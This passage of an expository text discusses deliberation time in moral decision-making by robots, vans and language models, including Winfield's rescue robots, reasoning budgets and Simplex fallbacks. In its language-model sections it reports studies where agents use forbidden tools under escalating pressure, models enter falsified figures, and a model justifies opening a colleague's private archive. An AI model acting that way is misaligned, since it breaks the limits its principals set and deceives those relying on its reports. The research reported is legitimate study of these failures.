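Calculating the exact value of a computation means accounting for everything the system might compute afterwards, which can be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore used a one-step, or *myopic*, approximation, which assumes the system will perform one more computation and then act. This gives the right answer for the curve above because each moment of deliberation adds less than the one before, so if the next moment is not worth the delay, no later one is either.

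The approximation fails when several computations improve the choice only in combination. In Kanwal and colleagues' moderation example, the planner makes the same wrong choice at every depth from two steps to six. A third step would not change the choice, so a planner that used the one-step rule with an accurate estimate of that step's value would stop after two. Five more steps would lead it to the right sanction and remove a regret of 0.32. Even with a penalty of 0.02 per step, the total penalty for those five steps would be only 0.10.

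A designer can avoid this error by valuing several computations together, or by computing a stopping policy that takes later steps into account. Hansen and Zilberstein take the second approach in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), using dynamic programming, the method that produced the ACAS X table. Their framework accounts for uncertainty about how fast an answer will improve and for the time spent checking its progress.

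Checking progress can greatly increase the net gain from deliberation. Suppose that deliberation gains nothing until the program finds a single improvement worth 10, which takes 0.1 s on average and is equally likely to happen at any moment. Averaged over many runs, the gain follows the curve in the example. A system that can't check its progress should stop after 0.16 s, for a net gain of 4.8. A system that can detect the improvement should continue until it finds it, even past 0.16 s, because its chance of success in the next moment is the same as at the start. Without a deadline, its expected net gain is 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8.

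### Why moral quality is hard to plot

A route planner's developers can compute the shortest route overnight and compare it with the planner's answer after 10, 50 and 100 ms. The planner can also measure the length of its current route while it runs. For a moral choice, the developers first have to agree on a standard and then find out what would have happened under each alternative. The cases that matter most are also rare. If 999 of every 1,000 test scenes are nearly empty streets, the average results may show no benefit from deliberating longer than 50 ms, even though the remaining scene, with three people at the kerb, needs 200 ms.

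A running planner cannot reliably judge the moral quality of its current plan either, because its harm estimate leaves out anyone it has not yet considered. Suppose the van plans to swerve around the child and estimates no harm. It refines the path for 80 ms, and the estimate stays at zero. Then it considers the cyclist beside it for the first time, and the estimate rises to 0.6. Braking would cause a harm of 0.1, so the van switches to braking. The true quality of its choice improves by 0.5 in one step, right after a period in which further deliberation seemed pointless.

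A steady estimate may mean that the plan is good, or that the planner keeps rechecking the same people. One precaution is to ignore the stopping rule until the planner has at least roughly considered everyone the sensors have detected, though this doesn't help people the sensors have missed.

### Whom and what to consider first

When a search may end at any moment, the order in which it evaluates options affects the result. The planner should evaluate the fallback action first, so that the system always has an answer. The plan from the previous cycle is a good second candidate, because it is probably still sound and takes little work to update. After that, the planner should favour options that will soon become unavailable. The car in the braking example can wait 0.6 s before braking but 0.77 s before swerving, so it should evaluate braking first.

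When people are involved, it is sensible for a system to consider first those for whom its choice makes the most difference, given both the probability and the severity of harm. Ranking them by distance takes less computation. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a small robot that had to pass five others in a corridor and simulated only those within a set "attention radius". The robot travelled slightly farther, but the chance that another robot would come too close fell to zero. Distance is less reliable on a street, where a cyclist 25 m away and approaching at 10 m/s may need attention before a pedestrian standing 5 m from the van's path.

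The order in which the planner considers people can also make its choices unfair. Suppose there are six people around the van, and the planner has 100 ms but needs 20 ms to examine the effects on each person, so it has to leave one out. If it takes people in order of the detector's confidence, it will leave out whoever the detector recognises least well. If the detector recognises wheelchair users poorly, they would come last in every scene, and the planner would often not examine the effects on them, even if its cost function gave everyone equal weight.

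A random order would give everyone the same chance of being left out, but one time in six it would leave out the person in the greatest danger. It would be better to spend 2 ms on a rough check of each person, or 12 ms in total, and use the other 88 ms to examine the four with the most at stake. The rough check should treat an uncertain detection as a reason to look again, since low confidence is little indication of how much danger someone is in. Ties should be broken at random, because a rule such as "leftmost first" would favour one side of the street.

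An assessor can look for such patterns if the system keeps suitable records. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a robot controller with an "ethical black box" that logs, with time stamps, the options the controller evaluated, their scores and the reasoning behind each choice (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*). A similar log for the van could show which people the planner most often failed to reach.

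### A robot that predicts consequences

A series of experiments at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory shows what can happen when a machine deliberates repeatedly as events unfold. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a *consequence engine*, a simulator that predicts how each of the robot's possible actions would affect the robot itself and others nearby. They introduce the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and each gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

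| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a low-speed collision to keep the person out of the hole.

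In the real tests, the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, in a 220 by 180 cm arena. A second robot, H, stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. A camera system tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations because the robot's own computer was too weak.

The engine ran every half second. The simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 s of movement in each cycle. Winfield and colleagues chose to look 10 s ahead, which allowed about 30 actions per cycle. They tested a grid of 30 destinations in a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Covering the whole arena at the same spacing would have required about 120 destinations and two seconds per cycle.

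When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, the robot left its route and moved into H's path, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H away. The robot then continued to its goal. This also worked every time, although the simulation inaccurately modelled H's path as perfectly straight. The engine kept no memory between cycles and started each one from newly measured positions, so its errors shrank as the robot approached H.

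### Two to rescue at once

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and pointed both towards the hole from the same distance. They gave the robot no rule for choosing between them. Winfield gives the results of the 33 runs on his blog:

| Rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot had enough time to rescue one of them but often failed. Videos showed that it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other almost immediately and changed direction, losing so much time that both reached the hole. In one run, it detected both dangers 5.7 s after the start, and by 10.5 s it was too late to help either. The engine ran about ten times in between. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this "dithering" to the robot's ability to change its decision every half second.

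The successes depended partly on luck. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot went to that one. In three runs, the robot finished quickly enough to reach the other as well.

The failure rate of 42 per cent is a poor guide to other settings, because the researchers deliberately set up a near tie. But the experiment does show that a system can fail even when each of its decisions is reasonable. At each cycle, the robot could reasonably have chosen either rescue. The engine compared the two as if the robot were choosing for the first time, and ignored the drawbacks of switching repeatedly. Starting afresh each cycle had helped the robot to intercept H when H was alone, but it also meant that the engine gave no preference to a rescue already under way.

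### Committing to a choice

Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 but decided against it, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide whose life matters more, but a weaker one for leaving the robot free to switch, since almost any moral view would prefer saving one to saving neither. The robot could have chosen by coin toss, which treats both alike, and then kept to that choice.

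*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (slides by Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) dismisses remembering the first decision and sticking to it as "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this experiment, in which the robot rescued 22 of the 66 stand-ins. It would have saved 33 if it had always completed one rescue and then stopped. But the objection is reasonable where the first choice may be a mistake. For example, a robot that sets off towards a mannequin should turn round when it detects a person in the water.

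A compromise is to switch only if the new option is better than the current one by some margin. Suppose two rescues are equally good on a scale from 0 to 1, but each cycle's comparison has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a margin, the robot changes target in half of all cycles. With a margin of 0.2, it changes in 2.3 per cent of cycles, and the chance of any change in ten cycles is about 21 per cent.

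The same margin also makes the robot slower to correct real mistakes. If the other rescue is truly better by 0.15, a robot without a margin picks it in 93 per cent of cycles. With the margin, the robot switches in only 31 per cent, so it takes about three cycles on average, or 1.6 s at the speed of Winfield's engine. A designer should therefore set the margin according to how far a change of course would set the robot back. The setback is small when the robot has just set off and grows as it gets closer to its target. The robot should also drop the commitment when it no longer serves its purpose, for instance because the person has stopped walking or is now out of reach.

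*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later version that used NAO humanoid robots. Instead of 30 destinations, it evaluated at most five, two at fixed locations in the arena and three on the other robot's predicted path. It discarded any destination the robot could not reach before the other robot did. Vanderelst and Winfield kept the list short so that the ethical checks would not delay the robot, citing evidence that people also compare only two or three strategies at a time. The checks ran about once a second, and the software enforced the best option only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best.

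This version intercepted a single robot heading for danger. Five points are probably enough when someone is walking straight towards one of two known places. In a busier setting, the best response may not be among them, in which case scoring them more carefully would not find it.

The margin may also have been too small, or of the wrong kind. When the researchers repeated the two-person dilemma with NAO robots, the rescuer changed target in three of five trials, and Winfield called the robot "pathologically indecisive". He says it ran the same code as in the single rescues. If that code included the margin, the scores must have changed by more than the margin. In an exact tie, a margin over the next best option would not trigger either rescue, while a margin over the current option would keep the robot on the rescue it had already begun.

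Bremner and colleagues reduced switching differently, by treating two options as equal on a measure if both are good enough. They set the threshold for a person's distance from danger at 1.5 m, so plans that leave the person 1.8 m and 2 m away count as equally safe. The software then chooses between them on other grounds. A small sensor error makes no difference there, but near the threshold one can still change the result. Their robot also generates its three interception points only when it predicts that the person will come to harm, which saves computation the rest of the time.

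Committing to a plan also makes it easier for others to predict what a machine will do. Winfield describes a test in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other head on, each assuming that the other would keep going straight. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the other, both turned towards the same side at the same moment and had to correct themselves, as people sometimes do on a pavement. A van that keeps revising its path creates the same problem for a cyclist, who may already have moved to make room for the previous one.

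## Setting how long a language model reasons about a moral choice

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and many software agents, deliberates by writing, whereas a van's planner deliberates by scoring more paths. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. If it answers "yes" or "no" at once, it makes the whole decision with about one token's worth of computation. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token can build on everything before it, so the model can work out who an action affects in one sentence and use the result in the next.

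The more reasoning a language model writes, the longer it takes to decide. At 100 tokens a second, 500 tokens of reasoning take five seconds. The car in the braking example had a quarter of a second to deliberate, which is enough time for such a model to write 25 tokens, or about one sentence. Written reasoning therefore suits decisions that allow more time, such as whether to remove a post or let an agent open a file.

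Developers usually set an effort level or a token limit to control how long a model reasons, but the model may use far fewer tokens than the limit. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) allowed Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 1,024 reasoning tokens per question, and it used 33 on average. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tests seven models for biases in judgement, therefore separates the limit the researchers set from the number of tokens each model used.

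### What the extra seconds buy

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured the trade between speed and quality on 1,200 simulated decisions about laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample was worth 1, accepting a bad one −1 and rejecting either 0, apart from small deductions for handling. The researchers could calculate the best choice exactly and so measure regret, though the decisions were not moral ones. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, with and without reasoning.

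| Setting | Regret | Cost per 1,000 decisions | Time exceeded by the slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.268 | $0.31 | – |
| Low effort | 0.057 | $0.55 | 8.6 s |
| High effort | no further reduction detected | $0.75 | 14.2 s |

Low-effort reasoning removed about four fifths of the regret, largely by making one kind of mistake less frequent. Without reasoning, the model often asked to continue working on a sample it should have accepted, even though the stated durations left no time for more work. For a platform that makes ten million decisions a day, low-effort reasoning at these prices would add about $2,400 a day, though the delay may be a more serious problem than the expense.

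The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 already had a regret of 0.062 in its fast mode and 0.047 with reasoning, but the difference was too small for the study to confirm. A designer therefore needs a separate performance profile for each model.

A deadline can remove much of the benefit of reasoning, because a model may reason longest about the cases where reasoning helps most. Barazandeh and colleagues ran another 1,200 decisions in which software replaced any answer later than 2.1 s with the fallback action, which was to reject the sample. Haiku's late answers would have gained about 0.25 over the fallback on average, while those that arrived in time gained about 0.05. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning would have gained 0.53, but none arrived in time. Under this deadline, reasoning delivered less than half the value of the fast mode. A repeat with 300 new decisions did not reproduce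 that ranking.

Separate averages for quality and speed conceal the fact that the answers that gain most may be the ones that arrive late. Suppose 60 per cent of answers arrive in time and gain 0.1 each, while the other 40 per cent would gain 0.6 each but arrive too late to use. The average gain is 0.3, and multiplying it by the on-time share predicts a benefit of 0.18 per decision. The real benefit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, because the late answers add nothing. An assessor should record the value and arrival time of each answer together.

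### Approximating an agreement

A model can use its tokens on different methods of reasoning, so length is only part of the choice. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing among methods by what they achieve and the resources they use. Its moral ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they negotiated with perfect information and unlimited time. Each party must expect to do better under the agreement than without it, and nobody may deceive or coerce anyone else.

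Such negotiations are rarely possible, so the system approximates them, either by simulating one or by reusing an earlier result. The parties can settle a single case or something more general.

| What the parties settle | People negotiate | The system simulates | The system reuses a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | A meeting of everyone affected | Simulated bargaining | Precedents |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health body setting priorities | Inferring what weight an action seems to give each person | Stored weights |
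| A general rule | A legislature | Imagining that everyone followed the rule | Stored rules |

The meeting at the top left comes closest to the ideal and takes the most effort, and the stored rule at the bottom right ranks lowest on both. An unusual case can prompt the system to bargain again and store a revised rule. In one example, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. Enforcing the ban would go against the agreement it was meant to approximate.

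Levine and colleagues offer one formula for choosing a method, *m*. The system should maximise the expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)

where each Δu is one person's gain compared with having no agreement, and C(m) is the cost of the method in computing, storage and gathering information. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining and favours shared gains. Gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9. Suppose a stored rule costs 1 and simulated bargaining costs 10. If both methods would find an arrangement worth 25, the rule is better by 24 to 15. If the rule would produce only 9 and bargaining 25, bargaining is better by 15 to 8. This is the value of computation applied to whole methods.

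Because the formula multiplies people's gains, two losses produce a positive number. If two people each lose 3, the product is 9. A system using the formula would therefore have to exclude arrangements that leave anyone worse off, as the idea of mutual benefit implies. The product also depends on the units. Doubling the scale for everyone's gains multiplies it by 4 for two people and by 16 for four, but does not change the cost of computing. The system would then deliberate longer over the same situation, so a designer would have to justify the units before using the formula to set a time limit.

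### Rules, bargaining or a choice between them

The experiment in the same paper used 240 invented cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. In half, which Levine and colleagues called easy, breaking it would do serious harm for a small benefit to one party. In the other half, the hard cases, it would do little harm and benefit everyone. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with four prompts:

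- The minimal prompt asked only for "yes" or "no".
- The rule-based prompt told the model to find the obvious rules and apply them.
- The bargaining prompt told it to list the people involved, consider possible actions and simulate a negotiation.
- The mixed prompt told it to choose between rules and bargaining according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

In one hard case, an agent needs an old work email to save a project worth $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. The email is in the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away and can't be reached. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when given the minimal or rule-based prompt. When given either of the other two prompts, it reasoned that Chloe would consent because she would benefit too.

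All four prompts gave nearly perfect accuracy on the easy cases. On the hard ones, the rule-based prompt used few tokens and did badly, while simulated bargaining stayed nearly perfect. Bargaining also used the most tokens on both easy and hard cases. The mixed prompt used more tokens than the rule-based prompt but fewer than bargaining, and it was usually accurate because models mostly chose rules for easy cases and chose bargaining more often for hard ones. The mixed prompt helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

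High accuracy here mainly shows that the models can follow the bargaining method, because the researchers set the correct answers according to mutual benefit and the bargaining prompt told the models to treat the result of the bargain as the moral answer. The correct answer was also "yes" in every hard case and "no" in every easy one, so a model could have scored well just by noticing large benefits. That shortcut could fail in real cases, where a fraudster might invent a million-dollar deadline to persuade an agent to open a restricted file.

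Simulated consent also differs from actual consent. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) follows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. Chloe might benefit from this search but still reject the principle that agents may search private archives whenever the project is valuable enough. The bargaining prompt made that objection harder to raise because it instructed the model to assume the decision would not set a precedent.

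### The cost of choosing a method

The mixed prompt adds computation, since the model has to estimate how much each method would need before it uses one. Suppose choosing a method takes 100 tokens, applying a rule 150 and bargaining 900. An easy case then takes 250 tokens instead of 150, and a hard one 1,000 instead of 900. Choosing still saves tokens compared with always bargaining, as long as the model bargains in fewer than about 87 per cent of cases. It never saves tokens compared with always using rules, so it is worthwhile over rules alone only if it leads to better decisions.

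Those better decisions depend on recognising a hard case before reasoning about it. A post may look like an ordinary insult until the moderation system recognises that the number at the end is the target's home address. The mixed prompt sent a case to the rules if it seemed standard or its stakes seemed low, so a mistake about either was enough to rule out bargaining. Levine and colleagues suggest training agents to choose methods by rewarding accuracy and penalising the resources used. That might make choosing a method quicker, but the training cases would have to include hard cases that look easy.

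A model may also drift from the method it has chosen. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told three models to use only contractarian reasoning, which bases morality on bargains between self-interested parties. Compliance was 94.2 per cent overall, but 81.4 per cent when another model scored the individual steps. Without the instruction, the models mostly used other theories.

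### Whether longer reasoning gives better moral judgements

A longer answer could agree better with human verdicts, be more consistent, give better reasons or follow a written policy more closely. It can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others, and the evidence differs for each.

There is little evidence about human verdicts. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested 12 open models on four moral datasets. Prompts that set out values, ethical theories or steps of reasoning brought the models' answers closer to the datasets' labels. These prompts both gave guidance and encouraged longer answers, so the extra length may not have caused the improvement. Smaller models trained on larger models' written justifications could also imitate them without extra computation when deciding, so developers can provide some of the benefit through training.

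On consistency, Madur compared five models with and without reasoning on 100 moral scenarios, asking each question three times in each mode.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Most verdicts stayed the same, and longer reasoning did not always mean more changes. Overall agreement between the models rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Of the 79 scenarios where they had all agreed, four had a dissenter after reasoning.

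Chance could explain part of this pattern. Madur sorted the scenarios by the answers the models gave without reasoning, and some of those answers would probably change on a second attempt even if the models still didn't reason. The models would then agree on some of the disputed scenarios and disagree on a few of the others. Madur reports that the increase in agreement would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Models that agree may also all be wrong, and no independent panel had established correct answers for the scenarios.

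Reasoning may have made some models less sensitive to irrelevant personal details. Madur wrote ten cases in three versions each, which differed in traits such as nationality or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three cases without reasoning and in one with it. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the number fell from two to one each, and for the other two models it stayed at one. This is encouraging, but the improvement totals only four cases across the five models. With reasoning, Claude and DeepSeek also gave consistent answers to nine of ten pairs of differently worded but equivalent questions, down from all ten.

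*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures another kind of consistency, how often models' answers match their stated values. For GPT-4o, an older model, the rate fell from 45.1 per cent when it answered directly to 42.2 per cent when it reasoned step by step.

Longer answers also give more reasons, but these may have little to do with the choice. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used language models as judges to analyse more than 600 responses from 13 other models to six classic dilemmas. Some models systematically gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose, regardless of model size or prompt. In 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios in Madur's study, reasoning changed the ethical theory that a model named as its basis. It changed the verdict less often. A polished explanation is therefore weak evidence that the extra time improved the decision.

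### When reasoning leads back to the rule

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the clearest effect of reasoning on conduct, comparing what small open models do with what they judge to be right. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a wait below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for her job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose honest reporting when it judged the case as an observer, but it entered a false figure in 20 of 32 runs when it had to act as Dana and reply with a single letter.

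Reblitz-Richardson then gave each model up to 512 tokens before it acted, either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation. Compared with restating, moral reasoning lowered the probability of breaking the norm by 8 percentage points in OLMo-3 and by 35 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With only 64 tokens, the reduction was not detectable in OLMo-3 but was still about 20 points in Llama, more than half the reduction with 512 tokens.

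OLMo-3 finished reasoning within 512 tokens in only 8 per cent of runs. In the rest, the software cut it off and required an answer. In a small check on 16 scenarios, raising the limit to 2,048 tokens left the decision unchanged in 12. A model that software can force to answer at any point works much like an anytime algorithm, even if its reasoning stops mid-sentence.

A further test used cases where obeying a written approval rule would harm an absent third party. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying the rule. In Llama the effect shrank to about a seventh of its earlier size, and the model moved towards contacting the person who could give approval. Following a policy more often is therefore a moral improvement only if the policy is good in that case. By contrast, the bargaining prompt of Levine and colleagues tended to make models break rules. A designer's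 instructions on how to reason can matter more than the amount of time allowed for reasoning.

### Telling an agent that time is short

In many experiments on "time pressure", researchers tell the agent that a deadline is near but don't change its computing time. One example is *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how readily an agent uses forbidden means. The agent gets a task, a permitted tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault.

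If the agent has not used the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. Other versions use threats such as financial loss or replacement of the agent. Across all six kinds of pressure, 12 models used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any messages and 46.9 per cent by the end. The final rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked directly, the models identified the tool as forbidden in over 99 per cent of cases, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the result.

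The urgent messages may not explain all of the rise in failures, because each one also gives the agent another round of up to 12 turns, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts as a failure. GPT-4o failed in 4.7 per cent of scenarios before any message. If it had the same independent chance of failing in each of the 13 rounds, it would have failed in about 47 per cent of scenarios, and it actually failed in 46.1 per cent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39 per cent, but the model failed in 78 per cent. Something in the test must have changed its behaviour, whether the urgent messages or the repeated errors. A control with 12 neutral reminders would help to separate these effects.

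Two related papers, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) and *Agentic Pressure* (2026), also place agents, such as medical assistants, under simulated time pressure. Both use a scale that distinguishes an agent looking for loopholes in a rule from one that breaks the rule while admitting it should not. This distinction could help an assessor detect trouble before an agent breaks a rule.

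An actual limit on computation can also harm decisions by stopping the model before it has finished. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) shows this effect on ordinary tasks. Increasing the number of tools on an agent's menu from 8 to 128 lowered its success rate by about 12 percentage points. In the setups where answers were often cut off, raising the output limit from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens removed most of this loss. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, cutting off the restatement of the situation raised OLMo-3's likelihood of breaking the norm by 3 percentage points and had no detectable effect on Llama.

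More computing time would help an agent whose reasoning gets cut off, but it may not help one that treats an urgent message as a reason to break a rule. For the second kind, a designer can remove access to the forbidden tool or let the agent stop and report that the task is impossible. In PropensityBench, an agent that tried to give up just received the next message.

Levine and colleagues marked breaking a rule under deadline as correct in their hard cases, while PropensityBench counts it as a failure. Both can be right, because the violations do little harm in Levine's cases and a great deal in PropensityBench's. An agent under pressure has to tell these situations apart, and a quick look may mislead it. When PropensityBench gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

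### Sending doubtful cases to a slower check

A designer can take the choice of how long to reason away from the model that makes the decision. In *routing*, a fast check screens every case, settles those that seem clear and passes the doubtful ones to a slower check. The fast check could be a small classifier or a language model that answers without reasoning, and the slower check could be a model that reasons at length.

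Suppose a moderation system receives 10,000 posts, of which 500 are hard. The fast check takes 0.3 s per post, and the slow check adds 8 s. The fast check can use a narrow or a broad definition of doubt.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Hard posts passed on | 80% | 95% |
| Easy posts passed on | 10% | 40% |
| Posts sent to the slow check | 1,350 | 4,275 |
| Average delay | 1.4 s | 3.7 s |
| Hard posts missed | 100 (20%) | 25 (5%) |

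With the narrow definition, the average delay is 0.3 + 0.135 × 8 = 1.4 s, compared with 8 s if every post went straight to the slow check. But the fast check settles 100 of the 500 hard posts without sending them to the slow check. The broad definition sends 75 of those 100 to the slow check, but it requires 2,925 more slow checks, or 39 for each hard post it catches. The slow check also makes mistakes. If it correctly decides 90 per cent of the hard posts it receives, 360 of the 500 get a correct slow decision under the narrow definition.

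The posts that most need thought, those that reach the slow check, take 8.3 s each, so all of them would miss a 5 s deadline even though the average delay is 1.4 s. A burst of doubtful posts can lengthen the delay further. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each answer came more slowly, and the share of reasoned answers that met a 45 s deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 per cent. A designer who broadens the definition of doubt therefore needs enough computing capacity for the busiest minutes.

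## Choosing what happens when time runs out

In the experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, the software rejected the laboratory sample when an answer arrived too late, which did little damage. In many other systems, harm continues while the software is still computing, as when a van keeps moving or an unreviewed post stays online. Every system with a deadline therefore needs a fallback action. If its designers do not choose one, the outcome depends on whatever the machine was already doing.

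### The bus that deliberates too long

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, imagines an autonomous bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose between three paths. It can continue straight over a 400 m cliff, stop by hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, or stop by hitting a car full of elderly people head-on at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If the controller is still comparing them when time runs out, the bus goes over the cliff, which Fox considers the worst outcome.

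Fox accepts that one such failure would not make the controller immoral, just as people would not call a human driver immoral for reacting too slowly. But he thinks nobody should call a machine moral if it deliberates too long in almost every situation where much is at stake, because it nearly always ends up doing nothing. Two programs that would give identical answers if given enough time can therefore differ morally because one is slower.

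Fox conjectures that all moral machines share some upper limit on their running time. This limit can be any computable function of the length of the input, so machines that took a year over each decision could satisfy it. The bus example supports the stricter requirement that the machine have an answer by the deadline.

That answer does not have to be the best one. The rule "choose the slowest impact" takes two comparisons and selects the cyclist. Many people would object because the cyclist, unlike the people in the car, has no protection. But if Fox is right about the cliff, either collision is better than the cliff, so using a crude rule is better than running out of time on a more careful one.

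In some moral theories, doing harm is worse than allowing it. That distinction is a weak defence here of a controller that does nothing, because the controller drove the bus towards the cliff. Its designers could also decide months earlier what it would do if it ran out of time.

### A simple controller in reserve

Many engineers prepare a fallback with a design called *Simplex*. It is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which software checks a system's behaviour while it operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a capable controller that engineers may be unable to verify fully, a simple backup controller and a monitor that chooses between them. In each control cycle, the design works as follows:

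1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the system would still be in a *recoverable* state afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a state from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.
3. If the state would be recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
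4. Once the system is safe and stable again, the monitor can return control to the capable controller.

Simplex always has a permitted action ready, whereas Arkin's ethical governor may leave a machine with none. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

The monitor has to switch controllers while the system can still recover. Suppose the delivery van is travelling at 15 m/s and its simple controller brakes at 7 m/s², so that it needs 16.1 m to stop, like the car in the braking example. If the monitor waits to switch until a stationary obstacle is 16.1 m away, and the brakes take 0.2 s to act, the van hits the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s.

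A common solution is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state could change in one time step. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s and the van could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the monitor should switch to the fallback about 21 m from the obstacle. The deadline for deliberation is therefore the last moment the fallback can still work, well before impact.

A gentler fallback has to start sooner. If the simple controller brakes at only 3 m/s², the monitor must switch to it about 43 m from an obstacle. This doubles the distance at which the monitor overrides the capable controller, even for many obstacles that the capable controller would have avoided smoothly.

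Frequent switching also has drawbacks. The simple controller may perform worse, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out, and each needless emergency stop is a false alarm. After a tenth of a second of braking, the van is slower and needs less room to stop, so a monitor with a single boundary would immediately return control to the capable controller, which might accelerate. The van would then lurch forward and brake several times a second. A designer can prevent this by requiring, say, 10 m of spare room before the monitor switches back, but the van then spends longer under the simple controller.

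*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) associates such rapid alternation, called *chattering*, with safety filters, another kind of runtime assurance. It recommends Simplex for machines with limited computing power, though the switching rule must still be safe without sacrificing too much performance. Designers can work out the rule in advance, which saves time during operation, or have the system prove its safety as it runs.

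Verifying the backup beforehand rules out some powerful methods, such as neural networks. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The checks take up part of the time budget.

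Simplex can't help once no recoverable state remains. By the time Fox's bus has only three paths left, each one ends in a fall or a collision. The monitor would have had to act earlier, for instance by limiting the bus's speed on the cliff road.

### Where a car should stop

An automated car's fallback usually ends in a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable state, normally a standstill, that lowers the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. To reach it, the car can brake in its lane, pull over, or continue slowly to a better stopping place.

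| Fallback | What the car must still be able to do | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Brake | Drivers behind, and anyone who needs the lane |
| Pull over | Steer, find a free space and detect people close to the car | Cyclists and pedestrians near the kerb |
| Continue slowly | Detect and avoid everything ahead | Anyone on the rest of the route |

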